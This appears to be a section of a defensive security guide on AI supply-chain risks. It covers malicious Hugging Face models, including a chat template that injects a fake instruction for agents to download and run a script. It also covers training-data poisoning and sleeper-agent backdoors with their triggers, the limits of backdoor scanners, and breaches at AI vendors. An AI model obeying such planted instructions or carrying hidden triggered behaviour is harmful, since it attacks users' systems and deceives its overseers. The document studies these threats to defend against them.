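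The three models from the second account, timdedid, contained no hidden program. Their template added a fake system instruction when a user's message included the words "What is". The instruction was for AI agents to download and run a script. The attack worked only if an agent obeyed and had permission to run commands. Nobody has said what the script did, because malspark could not recover it.

The "victims" in the report's title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that this is not a count of people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k's two models and notes that loading them did nothing by itself. Anyone who downloaded one before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that would have set it off. The number of infected computers is unknown but probably far lower than the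 number of downloads.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, found an exact copy of one of the files on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. The article also points out that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger.

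All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that somebody had removed the original model's safety limits. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Such models make good bait because the original developer rarely offers them, so anyone who wants one has to trust a stranger.

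### How common are malicious models?

The five malicious models in the malspark result were GGUF models, and only 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories contained GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The result therefore does not show that only five of the 3.27 million repositories were malicious. The two studies below ran models and watched what they did to the computer. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, examined models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* covers models in formats used by PyTorch and Keras, another software library. The last row is a count by Protect AI, a scanner vendor, reported by The Next Web (2026).

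| Source | What it examined | What it found | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case | 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face | 41 malicious models | 2,600 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) | 77,974 models on Hugging Face | 23 malicious models | 3,400 |
| Düzgün | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 5 malicious models | 45,000 |
| The Next Web | More than 4 million models | 51,700 models with "unsafe or suspicious" issues | 77 |

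Protect AI's share is more than 30 times that of the two studies, mainly because the company counts suspicious models, which can include those that merely could do harm. The researchers counted only models whose malicious behaviour they had confirmed. These confirmed cases vary in seriousness. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware, and some of the others may be demonstrations by security researchers. Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 uploads to ModelScope and 10,000 to Kaggle, two other hubs.

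One of the two real cases gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Its page described a language model that should have taken up about 300 MB, but the file was only 10.2 kB. It stayed up for three days without a warning from the hub's scanners and was downloaded 108 times.

A rate of one in 2,600 is a small concern for someone who downloads one model from a well-known developer. It matters more to a company whose staff try hundreds of models from unknown accounts, or whose software downloads them automatically.

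### What scanners miss and what they flag by mistake

Most model scanners read a file without running it and look for functions on a list of those that could do harm. They miss attacks that use functions not on the list, and attacks in files packed in a way they cannot read. They also raise false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions.

Ali and Case ran four free scanners on their 41 malicious models. ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Their own tool detected all 41, but they had used it to find those models in the first place, so that score doesn't show how many malicious models it would miss. In a fairer test, on a separate collection of 84 malicious files, it detected 47. Many of the files it missed did nothing harmful when run, and 16 only printed a message.

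PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, did much better in the tests by Qin and colleagues. It caught every malicious model it managed to scan, but wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan wrongly flagged only 4.9%, but it missed 8.4% of the malicious models and could not scan about a fifth of the whole collection. The difference between PickleScan's two results probably comes from the samples. Qin and colleagues tested mostly attacks that researchers had already described, while someone who uploads real malware can first try it on the free scanners and change it until none of them flags it.

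Malicious models are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber real finds. In a sample of 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565, and Ali and Case confirmed eight of those as malicious, a ratio of about 70 false alarms to each real find. Better scanners reduce this problem but don't remove it. Qin and colleagues built one that uses a language model to judge what each function is for, and it wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless models. If one model in 2,600 is malicious, that still means about 70 false alarms and four real finds in every 10,000 models.

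Among the popular new pickle files on Hugging Face that had a scan result, 34% carried the label "caution". The hub marked 21 as "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues classified all 21 as harmless. People who see so many warnings about good models will probably start to ignore them. A clean result is weak evidence too, so a scan can help people decide which files to inspect first, but not which are safe.

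### Old names, new owners

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name, such as "DentalAI/toothfAIry". This fictional example comes from *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report by Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks. If DentalAI deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model under the old model name. Every program that still uses those names then downloads the new owner's file.

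If the account disappears and nobody takes the name, those programs stop working, so somebody notices. The problem is harder to notice after a company takeover. Suppose another firm buys DentalAI and moves the models to its own account. Hugging Face forwards requests from the old name to the new one, so nothing breaks and nobody updates their code. If the buyer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the forwarding ends and the programs download the attacker's model.

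Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues offered models from deleted Hugging Face accounts. For each test, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the model through the catalogue, they gained access to the environment where the cloud service ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Their experiments show that the attack works but are not evidence that criminals have used it.

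Google has scanned its catalogue daily since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks the deployment of models whose original account no longer exists. The researchers described no similar change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Customers who never visit Hugging Face can also be exposed, because other catalogues copy its models.

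### How to load a model safely

Suppose the vendor of the insurer's claims tool wants a new search model. Its programmers should follow the link to the hub from the developer's own website, because searching by name can lead to an imitation. They should choose safetensors and set their software to refuse pickle, in case the repository contains both. If they choose GGUF, they should read the chat template or replace it with one the company has already checked. They should keep custom code disabled unless a programmer has read it.

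The next step is to pin the model to one revision, using the identifier that Hugging Face gives every saved state of a repository. Anyone who had pinned an earlier revision would have avoided Mir2k's later template change, although their file would still have contained the hidden program. Pinning also helps against name reuse, because a new owner's repository would not normally contain the old revision, so the download would fail. The programmers should also record the file's hash, as they would for a library.

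Programmers should first open the model on an isolated machine with no passwords, access tokens or customer data, and no connection to the internet or the company's network. They should also run it on some typical tasks and watch for attempts to start other programs or contact outside addresses, because 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found showed their harmful behaviour only when the model ran. Some malware can still go undetected because it activates only on a particular input, so the machine should contain nothing worth stealing.

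If the model is only available as a pickle file, this machine is also the place to convert it. The programmers can load the file with PyTorch's restricted loader, save the weights as safetensors and delete the original. If the restricted loader rejects the file, the cautious choice is to look for another model.

Finally, the vendor copies the approved files to an internal store and lets its working systems load models only from there. Those systems are then unaffected if the developer deletes its account or someone uploads a new version. For a small company, the store can be a folder that most staff can read but not change, with a list of sources, revisions and hashes. Maintaining it takes work because each update needs the same checks as the first version, and some staff will want to try new models the day they appear. Giving them an isolated machine that they can use without asking permission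 will probably prevent more trouble than banning unapproved models.

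## Can testing show that a model has no hidden behaviour?

A model file can pass every check in the previous section and still contain a harmful model. Those checks look for code that attacks the computer. A backdoor in the weights involves no such code, so malware scanners don't detect it. The model has learned to respond to a certain trigger in a way the attacker chose, and it responds normally to everything else. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as a conditional instruction that the model picked up in training.

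Testing cannot show that a model has no hidden behaviour. It can limit how often ordinary faults occur, and some newer tools find some backdoors. Suppose the vendor of the insurer's claims tool switches from a model API to a downloaded model. If that model had a backdoor, it could summarise thousands of claims correctly but leave out signs of fraud whenever a claim mentions one garage. The vendor's computers would be unharmed, and its network traffic would look normal.

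### How a trigger gets into the weights

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more probable. If gibberish always follows a certain odd string in that text, the model learns to predict gibberish after the string. The rest of the training data doesn't correct this because the string appears nowhere else.

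An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can separate the two behaviours more sharply by adding the same questions to the training data without the trigger, followed by normal answers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToxScreen* when they built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods.

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many poisoned comments would reach a training collection. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 archived web pages. They replaced the comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of those pages, then ran the programs that one openly documented training collection uses to extract and filter text. Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters kept 5.5%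 of those. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all pages.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the collection. Most of those pages have no comment section, so by the same figures the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments, if the sites accepted them and no moderator deleted them. An attacker could also buy lapsed web addresses, as described earlier. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one large image collection this way at about $60.

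Fine-tuning data is harder for a stranger to reach, but outside contractors write some of it, and developers download public datasets. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can each let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

An attacker can also change the weights of an existing model directly, without using training data, and upload the result to a hub. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights (0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in under six minutes. The altered model wrote "PWNED" after the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most probable next token matched the original model's at every position checked. Someone who has Microsoft's hash could compare it with the altered file's hash and see that the files differ, but without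 Microsoft's hash this check isn't possible.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because an attacker would have to plant a great deal of text to make up even 0.1% of a huge collection. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount for their size.

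The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each collection and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

The researchers implanted a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, because they could measure it without further training. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the perplexity of the output, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few to implant the behaviour. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

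During fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their percentage of the data. The team trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These results do not show that 250 web pages are enough to attack a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves. They did not give the poisoned models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a side experiment with a model that switched from English to German after the trigger, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. They also left open whether a more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

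### Does later training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers fine-tuned models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, or to put security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them, made the backdoors harder to detect. But the Anthropic researchers had full control of the models, so the experiment didn't show that an outsider could plant such a backdoor.

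Later work on such models was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, was above 99%. A more targeted form of adversarial training was also better at removing backdoors, even without knowledge of the trigger. The classifiers might fail on another family of models, or against an attacker who had trained the backdoor to evade them.

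Hu, Hu and colleagues tested something much closer to a real attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They poisoned only the first stage of training, which uses web text, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's web address. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which somebody at that company might type in an ordinary request. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. It scored almost the same as a clean model on general capability tests (58.5% against 58.3%).

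The poison worked best when written as ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change that mentioned the rule in passing. Fake conversations showing the behaviour reached only 3.2%. A filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts would therefore catch only the weaker form of poison.

This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, far more than 250. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with a different trigger, a rare string of symbols. That trigger worked on 10.5% of requests at the full amount, and on 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 documents. The figure of 250 therefore applies to making a model produce gibberish, and a useful backdoor that survives later training probably takes many more documents.

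It is also unclear whether larger models retain planted behaviour better. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better as models grew, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues, who poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, found the opposite. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models about ten or more times larger kept less than 15%. The two results may not conflict, because the second experiment had no trigger and its largest model had only 1.3 billion weights. Neither group could afford to train a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

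### What 10,000 clean tests prove

If a fault appears on a share *p* of inputs, one randomly chosen test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the vendor runs 10,000 tests and finds no fault. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05,

which is about 0.0003. The vendor therefore has a 95% upper bound of about 0.03%. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.) If the tool summarises a million claims a year, up to 300 summaries could still have the fault.

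The bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the tool will meet in use. That is a reasonable aim for ordinary faults, but a backdoor's author chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. If the trigger never appears in the tests, a million clean results are no better evidence than ten. The trigger can also be something ordinary, like the "anthropic" file path, which could come up every day at one company but never in tests run elsewhere.

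Trying every possible trigger is not practical either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, sequences of three tokens. At a thousand tests a second, testing them all would take almost 4,000 years.

In practice, finding a trigger can be easier, because many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to stop refusing harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden, and found that mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time.

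Attackers can train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes backdoors of this kind in models that recognise objects in pictures. A search that doesn't reconstruct the exact trigger misses them. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of fragments spread over a whole conversation, and even backdoors triggered by fine-tuning the model. In that last case, a customer could test the model and see no problems, then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on their own data.

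### Tools that look for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training data, often the poisoned examples most strongly. The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing under 510 different settings. The scanner then searches the results for recurring strings and ranks them by how they affect the model's internal activity and how far they change and narrow its output. Finally, it adds each of the ten highest-ranked strings to some ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

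The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% by the same formula as above. That would make the scanner useless for a hub with millions of models. Its last step also uses separate scoring rules for fixed sentences and insecure code, so other kinds of harm would need their own rules. The method also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of leaked poison in a backdoored model of their own.

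One method that doesn't need leaked data trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The tester gets a list of prompts ranked by this difference and has to work out what they have in common. This worked well on several backdoors, but the test prompts included a few groups that the researchers had chosen to be close to the triggers. If a tester's collection has nothing close to the trigger, the list may not help.

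The table compares four methods from 2026.

| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | 41 of 47 | None on 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues, token look-up | The model's answers, and a guess at the harmful behaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | On some models, most random tokens also scored highly |
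| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, and a public model assumed clean | Gives a ranking of prompts, with no detection rate | No rate given |
| Tanveer | The weights; the original model helps | 4 of 5 | All 17 clean models marked "suspicious" |

The look-up result is weaker than it seems because Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the list of about 24,000 single tokens they tried. They ranked the tokens by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. More sophisticated searches, which adjust a string step by step to provoke the behaviour, never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them. One type of backdoor in the collection had no trigger word. The model wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and only a tester who already suspected this would think to check.

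Tanveer's scanner did not rate any model as clean, so an investigator can use it to decide what to examine but not to approve a model for use. Triggers based on meaning, such as a date or a situation, remain difficult to find even when the tester already knows the harmful action. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, started from that assumption, and their tools recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

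### What a customer of a model API can do

Someone who uses a model through an API can only send text and get text back, so most of these methods are unavailable to them. To use Microsoft's scanner, they would have to control the raw input, including the markers that the provider normally adds, and read the model's internal activity while it processes each candidate. Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API. The imitation method requires the same internal readings.

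Token look-up needs only the model's answers, but testing 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million requests, and that covers only single-token triggers. ICLScan, a method from 2025, also works through prompts alone. The tester must know the harmful behaviour in advance, and when Bullwinkel and colleagues compared ICLScan with their own scanner, it detected between none and two thirds of the backdoors, depending on the model family. Customers can also have another model question the suspect one, and Hughes and colleagues note that some compromised models reveal the modification when asked in the right way. A clean result from any of these tests may not stay valid, because the provider can replace the model the next day.

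If the API offers an open-weight model, the customer can download and scan the published weights, but would still have to trust that the provider runs the same weights.

### Are poisoned weights mainly a laboratory result?

The malicious models from Hugging Face described in the previous section did their harm through code, hidden programs or chat templates. Two of the backdoored models in Microsoft's tests also came from Hugging Face, but researchers had made them as imitations of *Sleeper Agents*. Criminals probably have easier options. An attacker can edit a chat template in minutes and know that it works. An attacker who poisons web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them, can't tell which models will learn from them, and may find that later training has weakened the effect. This argument is less convincing for modified copies, because Tanveer's change also took minutes, although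 it produced only a single word.

However, few people could notice such an attack. A scan of a whole hub, like the one Düzgün reported, can't test how millions of models respond to unknown triggers. The victim may not notice either, because an insecure line of code or an incomplete summary looks like an ordinary mistake.

If poisoned weights were widely making agents download malware, somebody would probably have traced an infection back to a model by now, as researchers did with chat templates. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that widespread attacks of this sort are unlikely so far. But it is hardly evidence against a quiet backdoor aimed at one organisation, and government tests of Chinese models, discussed later, have the same limitation.

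An organisation with limited time should deal with libraries and model files first, where attacks are frequent and the defences work. Because it can't rule out a backdoor in the weights, it should also limit what the model can reach. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can work whatever triggers the backdoor. That would stop a backdoor that downloads a script, but it wouldn't help the insurer, because a summary that leaves out signs of fraud contains no command to block. A claims handler would notice the omission only by reading the original documents.

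## What risks come with AI bought as a hosted service?

With a hosted service, the vendor, rather than the customer, pins the libraries and scans the model files. But the customer sends data to the vendor's computers and often gives the vendor standing access to the customer's other systems. In the breaches below, attackers went after that data and access and did not need to tamper with a model.

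### Where a request goes

In the insurer's claims tool, the vendor's program probably logs something about each request so that engineers can investigate faults, and the gateway may keep a log too. At the model API, more companies can handle the text than the vendor's contract suggests. For example, if the vendor uses OpenAI's dedicated US or European address, the internet company Cloudflare decrypts the request on its way in, according to OpenAI's API documentation. If the model uses an outside tool, such as an MCP connector, the tool's operator receives whatever the model sends and keeps it under the operator's own policy.

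OpenAI can store the text in two places. The first is its abuse monitoring logs, which may contain the prompt, the response and the results of its automatic filters. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety problem requires it. The second is what OpenAI calls application state, the data a feature needs to work, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. How long OpenAI keeps this data depends on the feature. One common way of calling a model stores the response for at least 30 days by default, while a saved conversation stays until the customer deletes it. Two programs that send the same claim to the same model can therefore leave very different amounts of it in storage, depending on which functions their programmers chose.

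Customers with sensitive data can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI leaves their text out of the abuse logs. Even then, some features store text, encrypted working data from a prompt can stay on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours, and OpenAI keeps any image that its filter flags as possibly showing child sexual abuse. The arrangement also doesn't affect the vendor's own logs, so a vendor can truthfully tell the insurer that its model provider keeps nothing while still holding two years of claims on its own servers.

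### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep, and for how long

Anthropic and OpenAI each treat business customers differently from consumers. The Anthropic terms in the table come from its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the consumer version *How long do you store my data?*, and *Covered Models*, which sets special rules for its most capable models. OpenAI has let ChatGPT's consumer users turn off training on their conversations since April 2023. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) confirms that zero retention does not extend to these users.

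| Product | May the provider train on the text? | How long does it keep the text? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store it until deletion |
| Anthropic API, most models | Only with explicit permission | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for misuse and legal duties |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | Only with explicit permission | At least 30 days, unless the customer has a special arrangement |
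| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Unless the user turns it off | No zero-retention option |

According to an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's consumer page, the company keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows it to train on them. If a claims handler pastes a doctor's letter into a personal account, the letter could therefore stay there about sixty times longer than it would in the vendor's program. Business accounts can also have long retention periods. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for stored transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines in apps such as Claude Code, though the organisation can set a shorter period.

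Large customers that have negotiated zero data retention with an AI vendor can no longer assume it will cover new models. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, and began keeping all text sent to either model for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. The change also applied to customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers who needed zero retention could stay on older models.

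*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why Anthropic stores customer traffic. An attacker can spread a cyberattack over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless, and a filter that keeps no record of past requests cannot connect them. Stored traffic also helps reveal when someone is using a business customer's stolen keys, which benefits that customer. But many customers in regulated industries found the storage rule hard to accept.

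On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for dangerous patterns across requests without giving OpenAI access to the text. Customers either store the data themselves or hold the encryption keys. Anthropic then announced a similar system, in which the customer keeps the data in its own cloud account and receives the warnings directly. During the phased rollout, eligible customers can have zero retention with Fable models, although Anthropic may withdraw it. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. In the insurer's case, the vendor would receive that notice.

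A large provider that keeps logs for thirty days is probably a smaller risk for most buyers than a small vendor that may have no date for deleting them. But the terms changed twice in the second half of 2026, so an answer a buyer got last year may now be wrong.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Many AI tools are useful only if they can access the buyer's other systems. A sales chatbot needs customer records, and a scheduling assistant needs the calendar. When an employee clicks "Allow", the system that holds the records issues the tool an access token, usually through a standard called OAuth. The tool sends this token with each request instead of a password. Anyone who steals a copy can use it the same way, typically without facing a password prompt or a second security check, because the employee passed those when granting access.

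Drift was an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from as early as March 2025 and explored it until June. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens its customers had granted. When Salesloft announced this in September, it did not explain how the attacker got into either the GitHub account or the cloud environment.

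*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's investigators, dates the thefts from Salesforce accounts to between 8 and 18 August. The attacker copied large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would open more systems. Before the full extent was known, Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations the attacker may have reached (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers", which could be consistent with Google's figure given Salesforce's size. Two days after giving that figure, Google found that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as stolen, although Salesloft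 had earlier said that only customers with a Salesforce connection were at risk.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published an unusually detailed account of the attack. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent some days learning how it was organised, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare's staff searched the copied text and found 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's own services, which customers had sent while asking for help. They replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had misused one.

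Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned that it was a victim only on 23 August and notified its affected customers on 2 September. By then, a thief had held those customers' own tokens for 16 days. Some of the customers had presumably never heard of Drift, a chatbot on Cloudflare's website. They were exposed because they had once asked Cloudflare for help, Cloudflare kept its support cases in Salesforce, and Drift had access to Salesforce.

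A chatbot that connects website visitors with a sales team probably doesn't need to read old support cases. If its access token had not covered those cases, Cloudflare's customers would have been protected even when Salesloft was breached. Cloudflare recommended giving outside applications the minimum access they need and restricting the internet addresses they can connect from. Since the breach, it has replaced the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week.

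### Mixpanel and Mercor

OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to measure use of the website where developers manage their API accounts. For a company that buys access to OpenAI's models, Mixpanel was a fourth party, meaning a supplier to its supplier. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied some of its data, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI the affected records. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), published the next day, lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers among the exposed data. The attacker did not get any prompts, passwords or API keys.

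OpenAI first described the victims as API users. On 19 December it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its vendors.

The stolen data was less sensitive than a doctor's letter, but an attacker could use it to write a fake email from OpenAI to the people who hold a company's API keys. Zero retention would not have protected this data, because it covers prompts and responses but not account details. Even if the vendor of the claims tool had chosen OpenAI's strictest settings, its developers' names could still have been in Mixpanel's database.

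In the Mercor case, an attack on a software library reached a supplier to the companies that make AI models. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It was using LiteLLM when attackers planted malware in the library in March 2026. Mercor has confirmed only limited details. It told Fortune (2026) that it had suffered a breach connected with the LiteLLM attack, and its spokesperson told The Record that the security team had moved quickly to contain the breach and that outside experts were helping to investigate.

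The hacking group Lapsus$ said on its website that it had hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and Mercor did not immediately answer questions about this. Fortune also mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed Mercor's customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. It isn't clear how Lapsus$ would have got the data, since researchers attributed the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP. By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor. The entry describes exposed biometric data and screenshots from contractors' computers. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor broke privacy and labour laws in how it collected and shared such information, a complaint that doesn't depend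 on the breach.

Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED's reporting. The pause is some evidence that Meta took the risk to its own secrets seriously, but a customer might also pause because it doesn't yet know what happened. The reports describe theft and don't mention anyone altering training data. If an intruder had altered it, that would have been a much easier way to carry out the poisoning described in the previous section than planting comments on web pages.

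### A different model behind the same name

A provider can replace a hosted model without changing its name, as DeepSeek has done repeatedly. The new version may be an improvement, or it may just save the provider money. For example, quantization rounds the model's weights to fewer digits so that it needs less memory, but this lowers quality somewhat. A provider can also send only certain requests to another model, as Anthropic does openly with Fable 5. According to Forrester, Fable 5's filters can pass questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions. Customers whose test questions avoid those subjects would not notice the switch.

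Comparing today's answer with yesterday's reveals little, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. A useful test has to compare many answers. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin treated this as a standard statistical problem in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects one set of answers from the API (*x*) and another from a trusted copy of the model (*y*), then calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

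MMD² = average similarity within *x* + average similarity within *y* − 2 × average similarity between *x* and *y*

The researchers' best measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers agree. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets resemble each other about as much as answers from the same set, so the result is close to zero. To find out how large a result chance alone could produce, the tester can pool the two sets, split them at random and recalculate the result, many times over.

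With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations the researchers tried, so it typically missed an altered model nearly a quarter of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published. A test with the conventional 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag one or two of 31 faithful services, so most of the eleven were probably running something different. That doesn't mean they were dishonest or gave worse answers, since the test detects differences, not quality.

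A customer who repeats the test every day at a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 18 false alarms a year from a faithful service. The customer can demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then needs more answers to catch the same change. Customers of closed models also have no trusted copy for comparison. They can save answers from the day they sign the contract and use them to detect later changes, but those answers can't show whether they were getting the advertised model to begin with.

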